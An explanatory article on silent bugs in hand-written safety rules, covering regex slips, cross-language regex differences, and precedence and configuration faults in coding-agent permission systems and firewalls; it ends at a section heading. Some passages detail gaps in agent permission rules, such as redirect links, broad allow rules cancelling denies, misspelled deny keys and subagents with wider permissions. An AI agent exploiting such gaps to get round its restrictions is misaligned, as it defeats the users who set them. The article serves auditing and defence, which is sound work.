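# Silent specification bugs in hand-written safety rules and how to audit them

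## What is a silent specification bug in a safety rule?

A safety rule is a hand-written condition that software checks before it blocks, allows or flags content or an action, or refers it to a person. A rule has a silent specification bug when it misses inputs its author wanted it to catch, or catches inputs its author wanted it to ignore, and the mistake triggers no error message or alarm.

Many safety rules are entries in a list. A blocklist specifies what the software refuses, and an allowlist specifies what it lets through. Rules usually work together in a rule set, which consists of all the rules in force and the order and defaults that combine them. The defaults determine, for instance, what happens to a message that no rule matches.

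Administrators of Discourse forums keep lists of "watched words", which can block a post, mask the word, flag the post or hold it for staff (Discourse, *Watched Words Reference Guide*). Wikipedia's volunteers write edit filters, which check each edit against a pattern before the site saves it (Vaseva and Müller-Birn, 2020, *You Shall Not Publish*). Coding agents (language models that run commands on a programmer's computer) have permission rules that allow some commands, block others and require the agent to ask about the rest. Developers of language models use word lists to remove unwanted web pages from the training data. Researchers who test the models often count a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but".

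### How to read a regular expression

A regular expression, or regex, is a more advanced tool than a plain word list. It is a short notation for a set of strings (sequences of characters). The chat service Discord gives the example of "free Nitro", a phrase scammers use as bait because Nitro is Discord's paid subscription. Instead of trying to think of fifty ways to spell the phrase and entering each one, a moderator can write a single pattern that covers them.

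The software that interprets a pattern is called an engine. Engines differ in places, but nearly all share the notation needed here, and *Regular expression operations*, the manual for Python's built-in engine, covers all of it.

- Ordinary characters stand for themselves, so `nitro` matches "nitro".
- A dot stands for any single character except a line break. `free.nitro` matches "free nitro", "free-nitro" and "free_nitro".
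- A backslash (the "escape") changes how the engine reads the next character. Before a special character it takes the special meaning away: `\.` is an actual full stop. Before certain letters it adds one: `\d` is any digit, while a bare `d` is the letter d.
- Square brackets hold a character class, a choice of one character out of several. `fr[e3]e` matches "free" and "fr3e", and `[0-9]` matches any digit from 0 to 9.
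- Repetition signs apply to whatever stands just before them: `+` means one or more times, `*` zero or more, `?` zero or one, and `{6}` exactly six. `fre+` matches "fre", "free" and "freeeee".
- A vertical bar separates alternatives, and parentheses make a group, which limits how far the alternatives reach. `(free|cheap) nitro` matches "free nitro" and "cheap nitro".
- The anchors `^` and `$` tie the pattern to the start and the end of the text.

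Word lists often use the star too, but with a different meaning than in a regex. In Discord's *Auto Moderation*, the keyword `bad*` matches words that begin with "bad". As a regex, `bad*` matches "ba" followed by any number of d's, including none, so a search for it also finds a match in "bank".

Whether a rule distinguishes capital from lowercase letters depends on a setting called the case flag. Python's engine treats "Nitro" and "nitro" as different unless the author turns the flag on, whereas Discord ignores case unless the author turns that off. Discourse lets administrators choose for each word, but its "Download" button leaves the case setting out of the exported file. If an administrator downloads a list and uploads it again, every word becomes case-insensitive unless they restore the settings by hand. An entry that used to catch an acronym only in capitals then also catches the everyday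 word with the same letters, even though nobody has edited any word on the list.

What a pattern catches also depends on how the program applies it. A search looks for the pattern anywhere in a text, while a whole-text match succeeds only if the pattern accounts for every character. Programmers easily confuse the two, partly because the functions have similar names. *How Well Are Regular Expressions Tested in the Wild?* (Wang and Stolee, 2018) lists three examples: Java's `Pattern.matches` requires the whole text to fit, C#'s `Regex.Match` accepts a match anywhere in the text, and Python's `re.match` requires the match to begin at the start of the text but lets it end anywhere.

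*Python: use re.prefixmatch() instead of re.match() from Python 3.15* (2026), a blog post, gives an example of an error this open end allows. A check for six-digit train numbers, `\d{6}`, accepts "345071-in-abbey-wood" because `re.match` ignores everything after the first six characters. Python 3.15 adds a clearer name for the function, `prefixmatch`, because most other languages use "match" for what Python calls "search". The function still accepts trailing text under either name, so checking the whole text requires `fullmatch` instead. As a rule of thumb, a blocklist usually needs a search, because the forbidden phrase may be in the middle of a long message, and a check on the form of an input usually needs a whole-text match.

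### One missing backslash

Wang and Stolee also describe a bug report about a plugin for Maven, a tool that builds Java programs. The plugin contained this pattern:

`\d+\.d+`

The author meant the pattern to match one or more digits, a full stop, and one or more digits, as in 1.25. The second `d` lacks its backslash, so the last part matches one or more letters d instead. The patch added the backslash, making the pattern `\d+\.\d+`.

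In the faulty version, given the input "1.25", `\d+` matches the "1" and `\.` matches the full stop. The pattern then requires a "d", but the next character is "2", so the match fails. The input "0.d" passes, though the author surely never had it in mind.

Nothing in this sequence is an error to the engine. A pattern that looks for the letter d is valid. Python's engine, for example, raises an error when a pattern is malformed, such as when a parenthesis has no partner. But according to its manual, "It is never an error if a string contains no match for a pattern." Most texts do not match most patterns, so an engine that raised an error each time would be useless. The pattern `\d+\.d+` also has none of the three faults that Discord lists as errors a moderator can meet when saving a regex: invalid syntax, a pattern that grows too large when compiled, and a pattern that is too long.

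Safety rules use the same notation as the Maven pattern, so a missing backslash has the same effect in them.

### Intended set and matched set

Two sets make the idea exact. The intended set, *I*, contains the inputs that the author wanted the rule to catch. The matched set, *M*, contains the inputs that it does catch. A correct rule has *M* = *I*, and it can depart from that in two directions:

- Over-match, *M* minus *I*: inputs that the rule catches and the author did not intend.
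- Under-match, *I* minus *M*: inputs that the author intended and the rule does not catch.

For the Maven pattern, with whole-text matching, *I* contains strings such as "1.25", "2.3" and "10.0", while *M* contains strings such as "0.d" and "12.ddd". The two sets have no members in common, which is unusual, and the first sensible test would expose the bug. Bugs are harder to find when *M* and *I* overlap almost everywhere.

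*M* depends on the engine, the flags and the way the program applies the pattern, as well as on the pattern itself. For example, the input "0.d3" is outside *M* under whole-text matching, because the pattern has no place for the final 3. It is inside *M* under a search, because it contains "0.d", which matches the pattern. The plugin used a search, but Wang and Stolee use whole-text matching because it is simpler to draw.

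Which harm follows depends on the kind of list:

| | Over-match (*M* minus *I*) | Under-match (*I* minus *M*) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Wrongly blocked | Wrongly allowed |
| Allowlist | Wrongly allowed | Wrongly blocked |

The table assumes the usual defaults, in which a blocklist lets through any input it does not match and an allowlist refuses any such input. A forum blocklist that matches the letters "ass" anywhere in a post over-matches, so it also refuses a post about a passkey. The train-number check works as an allowlist, so its over-match lets in a malformed number. The Maven pattern fails to match 1.25, so a blocklist meant to stop decimal numbers would let 1.25 through, while an allowlist meant to admit them would refuse it. An auditor therefore learns very little from knowing that a pattern is too broad without also knowing what the rule does with a match.

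Rules that only flag content cause milder versions of both harms. An over-match wastes a moderator's time, and with an under-match the moderator never sees content the rule should have flagged.

### Problems that look similar

A crash is the easiest failure to distinguish from a silent specification bug, because somebody sees an error message when the engine rejects a malformed pattern. The crash can still be serious, since the rule may not work until that person repairs it.

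Some valid patterns are far too slow on certain inputs, because the engine's work grows faster than the length of the text. An attacker who sends such an input can tie up the processor until the service stops responding. *The impact of Regular Expression Denial of Service (ReDoS) in practice* (Davis, Coghlan and colleagues, 2018) studied this weakness. A slow pattern can have exactly the right matched set, so the fault is in how long the engine takes. A pattern can be both slow and wrong, but a tool that looks for slow patterns will not flag `\d+\.d+`.

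Disputes over policy are about *I* itself. Vaseva and Müller-Birn report that English Wikipedia's guidelines reserve outright refusal of an edit for severe cases that practically every well-meaning editor would object to, or for specific cases on which the community has reached consensus. If two editors disagree about whether some kind of edit belongs in either category, inspecting the filter's pattern will not settle the disagreement. They have to agree on *I* before anyone can check whether *M* equals it.

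The last case is harder because the author's aim is clear but no pattern can achieve it. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, accepts permission rules such as `Bash(curl http://github.com/ *)`, which a user might write to restrict the download program curl to addresses on the code-hosting site GitHub. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* calls such rules fragile and lists commands that the pattern misses. Some are ordinary under-matches that a better pattern could cover, such as an address that begins with https or an extra space after "curl". But a command can also name a short link at bit.ly, whose server then forwards the request to GitHub. The command's text does not contain the destination, and the link's owner could change the destination tomorrow. The same text could therefore belong to *I* one day and not the next, so no fixed set of texts can equal *I*. This gap is as silent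 as the Maven one, but the remedy is to move the check to where the destination is visible. Anthropic suggests blocking curl and similar programs altogether and letting the agent fetch pages through a separate tool whose rules name the permitted domains.

### Only a statement of intent can show that a rule is wrong

So far we have assumed that *I* is known. That was reasonable in the Maven case, because a bug report and a patch recorded the author's intention. Without them, `\d+\.d+` is a correct pattern for digits, a full stop and some d's. That would be an odd thing to want, so a reader would rightly suspect a bug, but couldn't confirm it from the pattern alone.

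In software testing, an oracle is any source of the right answer for a given test input. It may be a written policy, a comment beside the rule, a set of examples labeled with the correct decisions, or the person who wrote the rule and still remembers why. *I* and *M* are often infinite, so nobody can list and compare all their members. The oracle need not cover every input, because a single input where the rule's decision differs from the oracle's is enough to prove a bug.

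Whether a rule has a bug depends on the oracle, as an exchange in the comments below Discourse's guide illustrates. One user had added "test" as a watched word and found that it caught "你 test 好" but missed "你test好", which has no spaces around the word. Another user thought this was not a bug, because the feature matches separate words on purpose. Otherwise "ass" would catch "passkey", and anyone who wants the wider match can enter `*test*`. Both users had the facts right. In an English forum, the narrow rule is close to what most administrators intend. Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so in a forum in those languages the same rule has a bug even if it matches exactly the same set of strings, because it misses much of what its author wants to catch.

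Even a rule's name can be an unreliable guide to what the rule is meant to catch. Vaseva and Müller-Birn open their account of Wikipedia's filters with an editor who adds the string "57SJ7JHWYBJ3QAAGSXCQ" to the article on sea otters and gets a warning. The filter that triggers it, named "Shouting", looks for added text with five or more capital letters in a row. Judged by the filter's name, this is an over-match, because a random string is not shouting, but the match is correct if the volunteers who maintain the filter want it to stop junk edits in general.

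Discord recommends a small oracle that any moderator can put together. After saving a regex, the moderator should send a few messages that the rule should block and a few that it should allow. Writing these messages forces the moderator to decide what *I* is, at least for a handful of inputs. Discord adds that the messages should come from an account without moderator rights. On Discourse, too, the blocking rules do not apply to staff. When a user there asked why a post with a watched phrase had not gone to review, someone suggested testing the phrase and perhaps putting asterisks around it, then asked whether the post came from an admin or moderator account. The input to a safety rule often includes more than the text, so testing the right text from the wrong account can make a working rule look broken.

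## How does a small slip in a pattern change what a rule catches?

Many bugs resemble the missing backslash in the Maven plugin. Most are slips of a character or two, a few are a wrong setting or function, and the engine still accepts nearly all of the resulting patterns. The quickest way to prove such a bug is with a witness string, a concrete input that the rule handles differently from how its author intended. The patterns below run as a search unless the text names another function.

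### Slips in host names

Rules about links often check the host name, the part of a web address that identifies the site. GitHub's *Missing regular expression anchor*, part of the documentation for the code-analysis tool CodeQL, has an example with two permitted hosts:

`^www\.example\.com|beta\.example\.com`

The author meant to match host names that begin with www.example.com or beta.example.com. But the vertical bar binds more weakly than any other operator in the notation, so the engine splits the pattern there first, and the `^` applies only to the left half. The right half can match anywhere in the host name, so `evil.beta.example.com` passes.

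That witness proves the bug but poses little risk, because whoever owns example.com normally controls every name that ends in it. The more serious problem is that neither half has a `$`, so the pattern also accepts `www.example.com.evil-example.net`, which belongs to someone else. Adding a `$` at the end of the pattern would not block that host, because the `$` would apply only to the right half. The pattern needs parentheses as well as both anchors: `^(www|beta)\.example\.com$`.

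A second example comes from GitHub's *Incomplete regular expression for hostnames*:

`^((www|beta).)?example.com`

The author meant the pattern to match example.com, with or without "www." or "beta." in front. An unescaped dot matches any character, so the pattern also accepts `wwwXexample.com`, a separate domain that an attacker could register. GitHub's fix puts a backslash before each dot. The fixed pattern rejects `wwwXexample.com` but still has no `$` to mark the end of the string, so `example.com.evil-example.net` gets through.

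The pattern `https?://www\.example\.com/` is meant to check that an address begins with the permitted site. Because it lacks a leading `^`, a search finds the permitted site anywhere in the address, including after the question mark, where whoever writes the link can put any text. A witness is `http://evil-example.net/?x=http://www.example.com/`. GitHub's documentation gives this witness without the "www.", and the pattern doesn't match that version, so it is worth running a witness string before relying on it, even one from documentation. Adding `^` fixes the pattern, and no `$` is needed here because the slash after "com" already marks the end of the host name.

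### Where does the text end?

Even an author who remembers both anchors can get the wrong result, because `$` behaves differently across languages. In JavaScript, Go and Rust, it matches only at the very end of the text. In Python, PHP, Perl and .NET, it also matches just before a final newline, the invisible character that ends a line (`\n`).

The pattern `^\d{6}$` is meant to accept exactly six digits, but in Python it also accepts "345071\n". If a program later copies that value into a file with one entry per line, the file gets an unexpected line break. Because `$` behaves differently in Go, a rule can also under-match there. A blocklist with the pattern `free nitro$` catches "free nitro\n" in Python but misses it in Go.

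The Open Source Security Foundation's rationale for its guide *Correctly Using Regular Expressions for Secure Input Validation* traces the differing meanings of `$` to Perl. In the older Unix notation, `$` meant the end of the text. Perl keeps the newline when it reads a line from a file, and it redefined `$` to match before that newline. PCRE, a widely used library, copied Perl's notation and carried the new meaning into other software. In Ruby, `^` and `$` match at the start and end of every line, so `^\d{6}$` accepts "hello\n345071" because its second line is a six-digit number.

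In its guide, OpenSSF first recommends using a function that requires the whole text to match. If none is available, it recommends putting parentheses around any alternatives and using anchors that have only one meaning on that platform. In most engines these are `\A` for the start and `\z` for the end. JavaScript has neither, but its `^` and `$` match only the start and end of the text by default. Python's traditional end anchor is a capital `\Z`, but it has also accepted `\z` since version 3.14, released in October 2025.

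Java's `$` is permissive, as a table in OpenSSF's rationale shows, but the guide lists it as strict. The evidence for "strict" was an OpenSSF test that ran `"x\n".matches("x$")` on several versions of Java and got "false" each time. However, Java's `matches` requires a whole-text match, and `x$` leaves the newline unmatched, so the result is "false" whichever meaning `$` has. The test needed a search instead. A bug report to OpenJDK, the project that develops Java, used the search function `find` and got "true". OpenJDK's *Document the default behavior of '$' in regular expressions correctly* later changed Java's specification to describe the permissive meaning, which it calls long-standing behavior.

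### Words inside other words

Suppose a moderator enters the pattern `scam` to catch messages about scams. The pattern also catches "Squirrels scamper up the oak". This is the Scunthorpe problem, named after an English town whose name contains an obscene word.

The usual fix is `\b`, which matches at the beginning or end of a word. In an example from Python's *re* manual, `\bat\b` matches "at" and "(at)" but not "atlas". Similarly, `\bscam\b` no longer matches the squirrel example, but it also misses "These are scams", because the "m" is not at the end of the word.

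The pattern `\bscams?\b` matches "scam" and "scams" but not "scammer" or "scamming". Dropping the second `\b` makes it match all four, but also "scamper". Word boundaries alone can't separate "scammer" from "scamper", so the author has to list the endings to match or the words to exclude.

The regex engine and its flags also determine which characters count as part of a word. Python counts letters, digits and the underscore, so `\bscam\b` misses "scam_alert". By default, it counts letters from every script, so `\btest\b` misses "你test好", the text from the Discourse discussion. Under Python's ASCII flag, the only letters that count are unaccented Latin ones, so the same pattern catches that text. But the flag also makes "é" a non-word character, so `\bcaf\b` matches part of "café".

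### Capital letters

A missing case flag usually causes an under-match. In Python, for example, the pattern `free nitro` misses "FREE NITRO". The author can turn on the ignore-case flag or put `(?i)` at the start of the pattern.

Discord ignores case by default, so forgetting the case setting there makes a rule match too much instead. A rule for WHO, the World Health Organization, then catches "who" in almost any conversation.

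### Backslashes that disappear on the way

Authors often store patterns in JSON or YAML configuration files. In JSON, `\b` stands for a backspace character. If a moderator types `"\bscam\b"` into a JSON file, the file loads without an error, and the engine receives a pattern that begins and ends with a backspace. Ordinary messages don't contain backspaces, so the rule misses even "This is a scam". The correct entry is `"\\bscam\\b"`, because JSON turns each double backslash into a single one.

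Other lost backslashes cause a visible error or do no harm. JSON has no `\d` escape, so a file that contains `"\d{6}"` fails to load. JSON reads `\n` as a real newline, which normally matches the same text in a pattern as the regex escape `\n`.

YAML handles backslashes much like JSON inside double quotes but keeps every backslash inside single quotes. Someone who copies the doubled backslashes from JSON into single quotes gets a pattern that matches literal backslashes. The rule then catches the text `\bscam\b` but misses ordinary mentions of a scam.

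Patterns in program code have the same problem. In an ordinary JavaScript string, `"\d{6}"` silently becomes `d{6}`, which accepts "dddddd" and rejects "345071", and `"example\.com"` becomes a pattern with an unescaped dot. Python keeps the backslash in an escape it doesn't recognize and issues a warning, but it turns `\b` into a backspace, as JSON does. Python's manual therefore recommends raw strings, which have an `r` before the opening quotation mark and leave backslashes unchanged. *Demystifying Regular Expression Bugs* (2021) also attributes the fragility of escapes to differences between languages.

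### Search instead of a whole-text match

Using `re.search` would make the train-number check from the previous section even looser. The pattern `\d{6}` would then accept "order 12345678", which contains six digits in a row but no train number. The reverse mistake causes an under-match. For example, a blocklist that applies `free nitro` with `re.fullmatch` misses "get free nitro here".

For checks on the form of an input, `fullmatch` prevents several slips at once. It needs no anchors, requires each alternative to account for the whole text, and doesn't let a final newline get past a `$`. Some software has no whole-text version of its regex check. OpenSSF mentions one example, Webargs, a library that checks the data users send to Python websites. Even the *Python* blog post behind the train-number example, which recommends `fullmatch`, still calls `match` in the function it prints as the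 correction.

### Moving a pattern to another language

A correct pattern can become wrong when a programmer copies it unchanged into software written in another language. In *Why Aren’t Regular Expressions a Lingua Franca?*, a study first presented in 2019, Davis, Michael and colleagues (2021) measured how often this could happen.

They first surveyed 158 professional developers, found through acquaintances and on the forums Hacker News and Reddit. Of these, 94% reused patterns, and only 21% were confident that they had never carried one from one language to another. The study reports that about half of the developers believed regexes to be a universal language, based on the 47% who designed patterns the same way regardless of the language. That figure doesn't quite show such a belief, since a developer can know about the differences and still not think of them while writing.

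Other work supports the general picture, though. In the interviews for *Regexes are Hard* (2023), many developers did not know that reuse carried this risk. One survey respondent wrote of the notation, "It is consistent across languages." *Is Reuse All You Need?* (2025) still describes developers as often confused by the differences.

Davis and colleagues describe their main experiment in a preprint of the study, *Are Regular Expressions a Lingua Franca?* They collected 537,806 distinct patterns from 193,524 open-source projects in eight languages: JavaScript, Java, PHP, Python, Ruby, Go, Perl and Rust. Five programs generated test inputs, typically about 2,400 per pattern. The researchers then ran each pattern as a search on its inputs in every language that accepted it, and compared the results. For 15.4% of the patterns, at least two languages gave different results on at least one input.

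This headline figure combines three kinds of disagreement, and one pattern can show more than one kind:

- For 8.1% of the patterns, the languages disagreed about whether the input matched at all.
- For 4.2%, they agreed on a match but not on which part of the text it covered.
- For 7.5%, they agreed on both but assigned different text to the groups in parentheses.

8.1% is the relevant number for a rule that only blocks or allows. The second kind matters for a rule that masks the matched word, and the third matters for a rule that extracts part of a text, such as a host name, for a further check.

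The risk of moving a pattern from one particular language to another may be well below 8.1%, because that figure counts a disagreement between any two of the eight languages. Java, Go and Rust mostly agreed with one another. However, the researchers tested only the default flags, and their list of causes does not include the behavior of `$` before a final newline. The total would probably be higher if it included that difference and other flags. The researchers also used engine versions from around 2018 or earlier, so individual results may have changed.

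Many of the disagreements came from notation that has a special meaning in one language and none in another. In JavaScript, `\A` and `\Z` normally match just the letters A and Z, so OpenSSF's recommended Python pattern `^(ab|de)\Z` would accept "abZ" and reject "ab". Davis and colleagues found 31 JavaScript packages that used these two anchors, probably by mistake. In PHP, `[[:digit:]]` matches any digit, but in JavaScript it matches one character from a short list followed by a closing bracket, so it accepts "d]" and misses "7". More than half of the unusual behaviors the researchers identified did not appear in the relevant language's documentation.

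Regex engines still have no common standard. Çakar, Lee and Davis (2026), in *Towards the Systematic Testing of Regular Expression Engines*, compared 22 of them and found that each has its own dialect. For example, given `scam|scammer`, engines in the Perl tradition take the first alternative that works, while engines that follow the older POSIX standard take the longest match. A masking rule with this pattern would turn "scammer" into "\*\*\*\*mer" in a Perl-style engine and hide the whole word in a POSIX one.

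Engines can also have bugs that make them behave differently than their developers intended. Çakar and colleagues counted 1,007 bugs in 11 engines, 35% of which produced incorrect matches. These numbers are approximate because a language model sorted the bug reports. Because of bugs like these, an engine update can change what a rule catches.

*On the computational complexity of JavaScript regex matching* (2026) describes another difference, involving the backreference `\1`, which repeats whatever text the first group matched. A rule writer might use `^(")?nitro\1$` to catch "nitro" with or without quotation marks around it. If the text has no quotation marks, the group matches nothing. JavaScript then treats `\1` as empty and finds a match, but in Python, Java and .NET the backreference fails and the rule misses the plain word. Go does not support backreferences, as *Formal Verification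 for JavaScript Regular Expressions* (2025) notes, and rejects the pattern with an error. For an auditor, an error is better than a silent miss because somebody will notice it.

### Which way each slip errs

The table sorts the slips by their usual direction and by what a reviewer needs in order to spot them.

| Slip | Usual direction | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor on only one alternative | Over-match | The pattern alone |
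| Unescaped dot in a host name | Over-match | The pattern alone |
| Missing anchor | Over-match | The intent |
| `$` before a final newline | Over-match, or under-match after a move to a strict engine | The intent and the engine |
| Short word without boundaries | Over-match | The intent |
| Word boundaries that lose plurals | Under-match | The intent |
| Missing case flag | Under-match | The intent and the flags |
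| Lost backslash | Under-match, often with an over-match | The pattern alone, as the engine receives it |
| Search instead of a whole-text match | Over-match | The intent and the function call |
| Move to another language | Either or both | The intent and both engines |

"The pattern alone" means the pattern gives strong grounds for suspicion, but even these slips can look the same as correct patterns. SonarSource's *Alternatives in regular expressions should be grouped when used with anchors*, a rule for automatic code checkers, classifies the first slip in the table as a bug. Yet programmers correctly use `^\s+|\s+$`, where `\s` is any blank character, to find spaces at either end of a text, and they intend each anchor to apply to only one alternative.

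A slip inside a negation also reverses the directions in the table. The pattern `free (?!trial)` catches "free" and a space unless "trial" comes next. It was meant to spare people who mention a free trial. But "trial" is a short word without boundaries, so the rule also misses "free trialware", which is an under-match.

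## How can correct patterns add up to a wrong rule set?

A rule set can make the wrong decision even when every pattern in it matches exactly what its author intended. Several rules often match the same input but specify different actions. The software then uses a precedence principle to decide which rule applies, and the author may have assumed a different one.

### Three lines, four orders

Here are three rules for the commands a coding agent runs, in the order they appear in the file:

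```
*            ask
git push *   deny
git *        allow
```

Git is a program that tracks versions of a project's files, and `git push` uploads changes to a shared copy. The star stands for any text, so all three patterns match the command `git push origin`. The author probably wanted the agent to use git freely but never push, and to ask before doing anything else.

Claude Code checks all the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and stops at the first match. A more specific rule gets no priority, so a deny rule for `git push *` blocks a matching command even if a narrower allow rule also matches it.

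OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, applies the last rule that matches a command, according to its *Permissions* page as of November 2026. If a rule that requires approval for `git push *` comes before one that allows `git *`, the later rule applies and the agent pushes without asking.

*Misconfiguration Management* (2019) explains that most firewalls, which decide what traffic may enter or leave a network, use the first rule that matches. An agent built that way would stop at the `*` rule and ask. Docker documents another order for its agents, in which deny rules come first, then allow rules, then ask rules.

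The table adds `git status`, a harmless command that only displays information. The last column lists the dead rules, those that can never take effect.

| Precedence | `git push origin` | `git status` | Dead rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny, ask, allow (Claude Code) | Refuses | Asks | `git *` |
| Deny, allow, ask (Docker) | Refuses | Allows | None |
| Last match (OpenCode) | Allows | Allows | `git push *` |
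| First match (most firewalls) | Asks | Asks | `git push *` and `git *` |

Only Docker's order does what the author probably wanted. The Claude Code row has an exception when the user turns on the sandbox, which restricts what commands can reach on the computer. By default, sandboxed commands then run despite an ask rule that covers every command.

The repair also depends on the software. In OpenCode, the author should move `git push *` to the end. A first-match engine needs that corrected list in reverse order: `git push *`, then `git *`, then `*`. In Claude Code, reordering doesn't help, but the author can delete the `*` line, because in Manual mode the agent already asks about most commands that no rule covers.

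When deny rules are checked first, an allow rule can't make an exception to them. In Claude Code, a rule that denies `aws *`, the commands for Amazon's cloud, also blocks `aws s3 ls`, even if another rule allows that command by name. OpenCode allows the exception if the allow rule comes after the deny rule, but this also means that one broad allow rule at the end of the list can cancel every deny rule above it.

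Claude Code permits some exceptions for file paths, and their order matters. `Read(*.env)` followed by `Read(!sample.env)` in the same deny list blocks every file whose name ends in .env except sample.env. If the two lines are swapped, the exception has no effect.

### Anomalies in ordered rules

Firewall administrators had this problem long before coding agents existed. *Firewall policy advisor for anomaly discovery and rule editing* (Al-Shaer and Hamed, 2003) addresses the difficulty of placing a new rule correctly among existing ones. *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies* (Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues, 2005) defines the standard anomalies for firewalls that apply the first matching rule.

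In the table, *M*₁ is the matched set of the earlier rule and *M*₂ that of the later one. The examples use agent commands instead of network traffic.

| Anomaly | Matched sets | Actions | Earlier rule, then later rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | *M*₂ ⊆ *M*₁ | Different | `git *` allow, `git push *` deny |
| Generalization | *M*₁ ⊂ *M*₂ | Different | `git push *` deny, `git *` allow |
| Correlation | *M*₁ and *M*₂ overlap, but neither contains the other | Different | `git push *` deny, `* --dry-run` allow |
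| Redundancy | *M*₂ ⊆ *M*₁ | Same | `git *` allow, `git status *` allow |

Shadowing means the later rule never takes effect, and Al-Shaer and colleagues call it a critical error. Generalization involves the same two rules in the opposite order. It is only a warning, because people write exceptions this way on purpose.

Correlation also calls for a warning. The option `--dry-run` makes a program show what it would do without doing it, so an author might reasonably allow it everywhere. The command `git push --dry-run` then matches both this allow rule and the deny rule, and the agent refuses it only because the deny rule comes first. An auditor can't tell from the rules whether the author intended that.

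A redundant rule doesn't change any decision, but Al-Shaer and colleagues still count it as an error because extra rules slow a firewall down. In a safety rule set, it can also mislead whoever edits the rules next. If someone deletes `git status *` to stop the agent from running that command, `git *` will still allow it.

An earlier rule can also be redundant if a later, broader rule has the same action, but only if no rule in between matches any of the same commands with a different action. In the list `git push *` deny, `git *` allow, `*` deny, the first rule is needed even though the last one denies everything, because without it `git *` would allow pushes.

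Al-Shaer and colleagues add a fifth anomaly, irrelevance, for a rule that no traffic through the firewall can match. The scam pattern whose `\b` turned into a backspace comes close to this, because ordinary messages never match it.

The same definitions work for a last-match engine if the auditor reads the list from bottom to top, and for Claude Code if the auditor first sorts the rules by action.

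Comparing rules in pairs can miss a rule that never takes effect. Suppose a first-match forum filter has three rules. The first flags all messages from members who joined this month, the second allows all messages from members who joined earlier, and the third blocks messages that contain "free nitro". Every member belongs to one of the two groups, so the filter never reaches the third rule. Neither earlier rule shadows it alone, but together they cover everything it matches (*M*₃ ⊆ *M*₁ ∪ *M*₂).

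### Faults in the configuration file

Sometimes the rules would work well together, but the software skips one of them or applies it to the wrong thing. The simplest cause is a misspelled name. JSON accepts any key, so if an author types "dney" for "deny", the file is still valid JSON. The mistake goes unnoticed unless the program checks keys against a list of known names.

Claude Code warns at startup if a deny or ask rule names an unknown tool, but it exempts names that contain an underscore or a star. Tools from external servers have names like `mcp__puppeteer__puppeteer_navigate`, so a deny rule that misspells "puppeteer" blocks nothing and doesn't trigger the warning.

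OpenCode lets plugins define new actions, which makes it hard to tell a typo from a plugin's action. Its current format calls shell commands `shell`, while the older one called them `bash`. A deny rule copied over with the old name would match no built-in tool, unless the software translates it.

A syntax error can disable a whole file. Claude Code's settings files don't permit comments or a comma after the last item. In an interactive session, Claude Code shows the user the error in a dialog. But in a non-interactive run, such as one started by a script, it skips a broken user or project file and continues. One extra comma can therefore remove every deny rule in the file in such a run. The command `claude doctor` lists what Claude Code dropped.

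OpenCode is set to ask the user if no rule matches, but this never happens because every agent starts with a base policy whose first rule allows everything. If an author adds only a deny rule for `git push *`, the agent runs almost any other command without asking.

OpenCode's base policy prompts the user before the agent reads files ending in .env, which often contain passwords. One example in OpenCode's documentation protects a folder with a rule that allows reading `*`, followed by one that denies reading `secrets/*`. The allow rule also matches .env files and comes after the base policy's ask rules, so it cancels the prompt for those files. Because the base policy already allows reading other files, an author who wants to protect the folder and keep the prompt needs only the deny rule.

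For most Claude Code settings, a developer's local file overrides the team's file, but Claude Code combines permission lists. A developer who writes a shorter allow list in the local file, expecting it to replace the team's list, still has all of the team's allow rules. To override one, the developer has to add an ask or deny rule, which takes precedence over allow rules no matter which file it is in.

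OpenCode also combines rules, but it puts each agent's own rules after the shared ones. Suppose the shared rules deny `git push *`, and somebody later adds a rule allowing the code-review agent to run all shell commands, to stop the constant prompts. That agent can now push. Subagents, which an agent starts to handle part of a task, use their own permissions rather than a subset of their parent's, so an agent that isn't allowed to edit files could start a subagent with permission to edit them.

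Al-Shaer and colleagues describe the same problem for networks with several firewalls, where each firewall's rules can be free of anomalies and still conflict with the next firewall's. OpenCode partly addresses this with a separate layer of deny-only policies, which it checks after the ordinary rules.

A rule can cover something different from what its author expects. Claude Code accepts the deny rule `Grep(docs/**)`, but this doesn't stop the agent's search tool, Grep, from searching the docs folder. The program checks searches against `Read` rules, so the author needs `Read(docs/**)`. In OpenCode, a rule for `grep` applies to the expression the agent searches for. Denying `secrets/*` there blocks searches for text that begins with "secrets/" but still lets the agent search inside the secrets folder.

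A rule's meaning can also depend on which file contains it. In a Claude Code project's settings, `Read(/secrets/**)` refers to a folder in the project. In the user's personal settings, the same line refers to a folder inside `~/.claude`, where Claude Code keeps its own files. Whether the rule allows or denies access can matter too. In an allow rule, `src/**` covers only the src folder in the current directory, but in a deny rule it covers folders named src at any depth below that directory.

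A rule can also apply to actions it wasn't meant to cover. In *Permission Implicit Coverage*, a post on Google's AI developer forum, a user complains that an ask rule for writing files also causes a prompt whenever the agent reads them. The user had explicitly allowed reading, but the write rule took priority.

**A catch-all that overrides a specific rule.** Issue 24999 in OpenCode's bug tracker concerns version 1.14.29, which used the older format. The user wanted an agent that could edit files only in the src folder:

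```
"*": deny
edit:
  "src/**": allow
```

According to the documentation for that format, the last matching rule wins. The specific rule comes last, yet the agent refused to write a file in src. When the user replaced the nested rule with a plain `edit: allow`, the agent could edit files in every folder. This one user's report doesn't establish the cause, but it illustrates how a wrongly blocked action can push someone toward a rule that allows far too much. OpenCode's current format avoids such nesting by putting all rules in a single ordered list.

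### Why hand-made lists are incomplete

A rule set can have the right precedence and a file with no errors and still lack a rule. People usually write a blocklist from memory or after an incident, so it contains the cases they have met. A moderator who wants to keep out gambling links can list twenty sites, but there are thousands, and new ones open every week, so the list gets less complete even if nobody edits it.

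Commands have the same problem, because a computer usually offers many ways to do one thing. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) studied 1,709 blocklists written for AI agents and found that most left out commands equivalent to the ones they were meant to block.

Some omissions are deliberate. If a site hosts both gambling and ordinary games, the moderator may leave it off the list to avoid blocking the games. Someone who reads the list later won't know about this gap.

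Each entry missing from a denylist is an ordinary under-match, and anyone who notices it can add it. However, nobody can tell when the list is finished. An allowlist avoids this problem because it blocks whatever its author forgot, but it also wrongly blocks more actions. Anthropic's documentation describes deny rules for shell commands as covering the form of a command that the agent usually produces, and recommends the sandbox where a restriction has to hold.

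### Bugs and the limits of matching text

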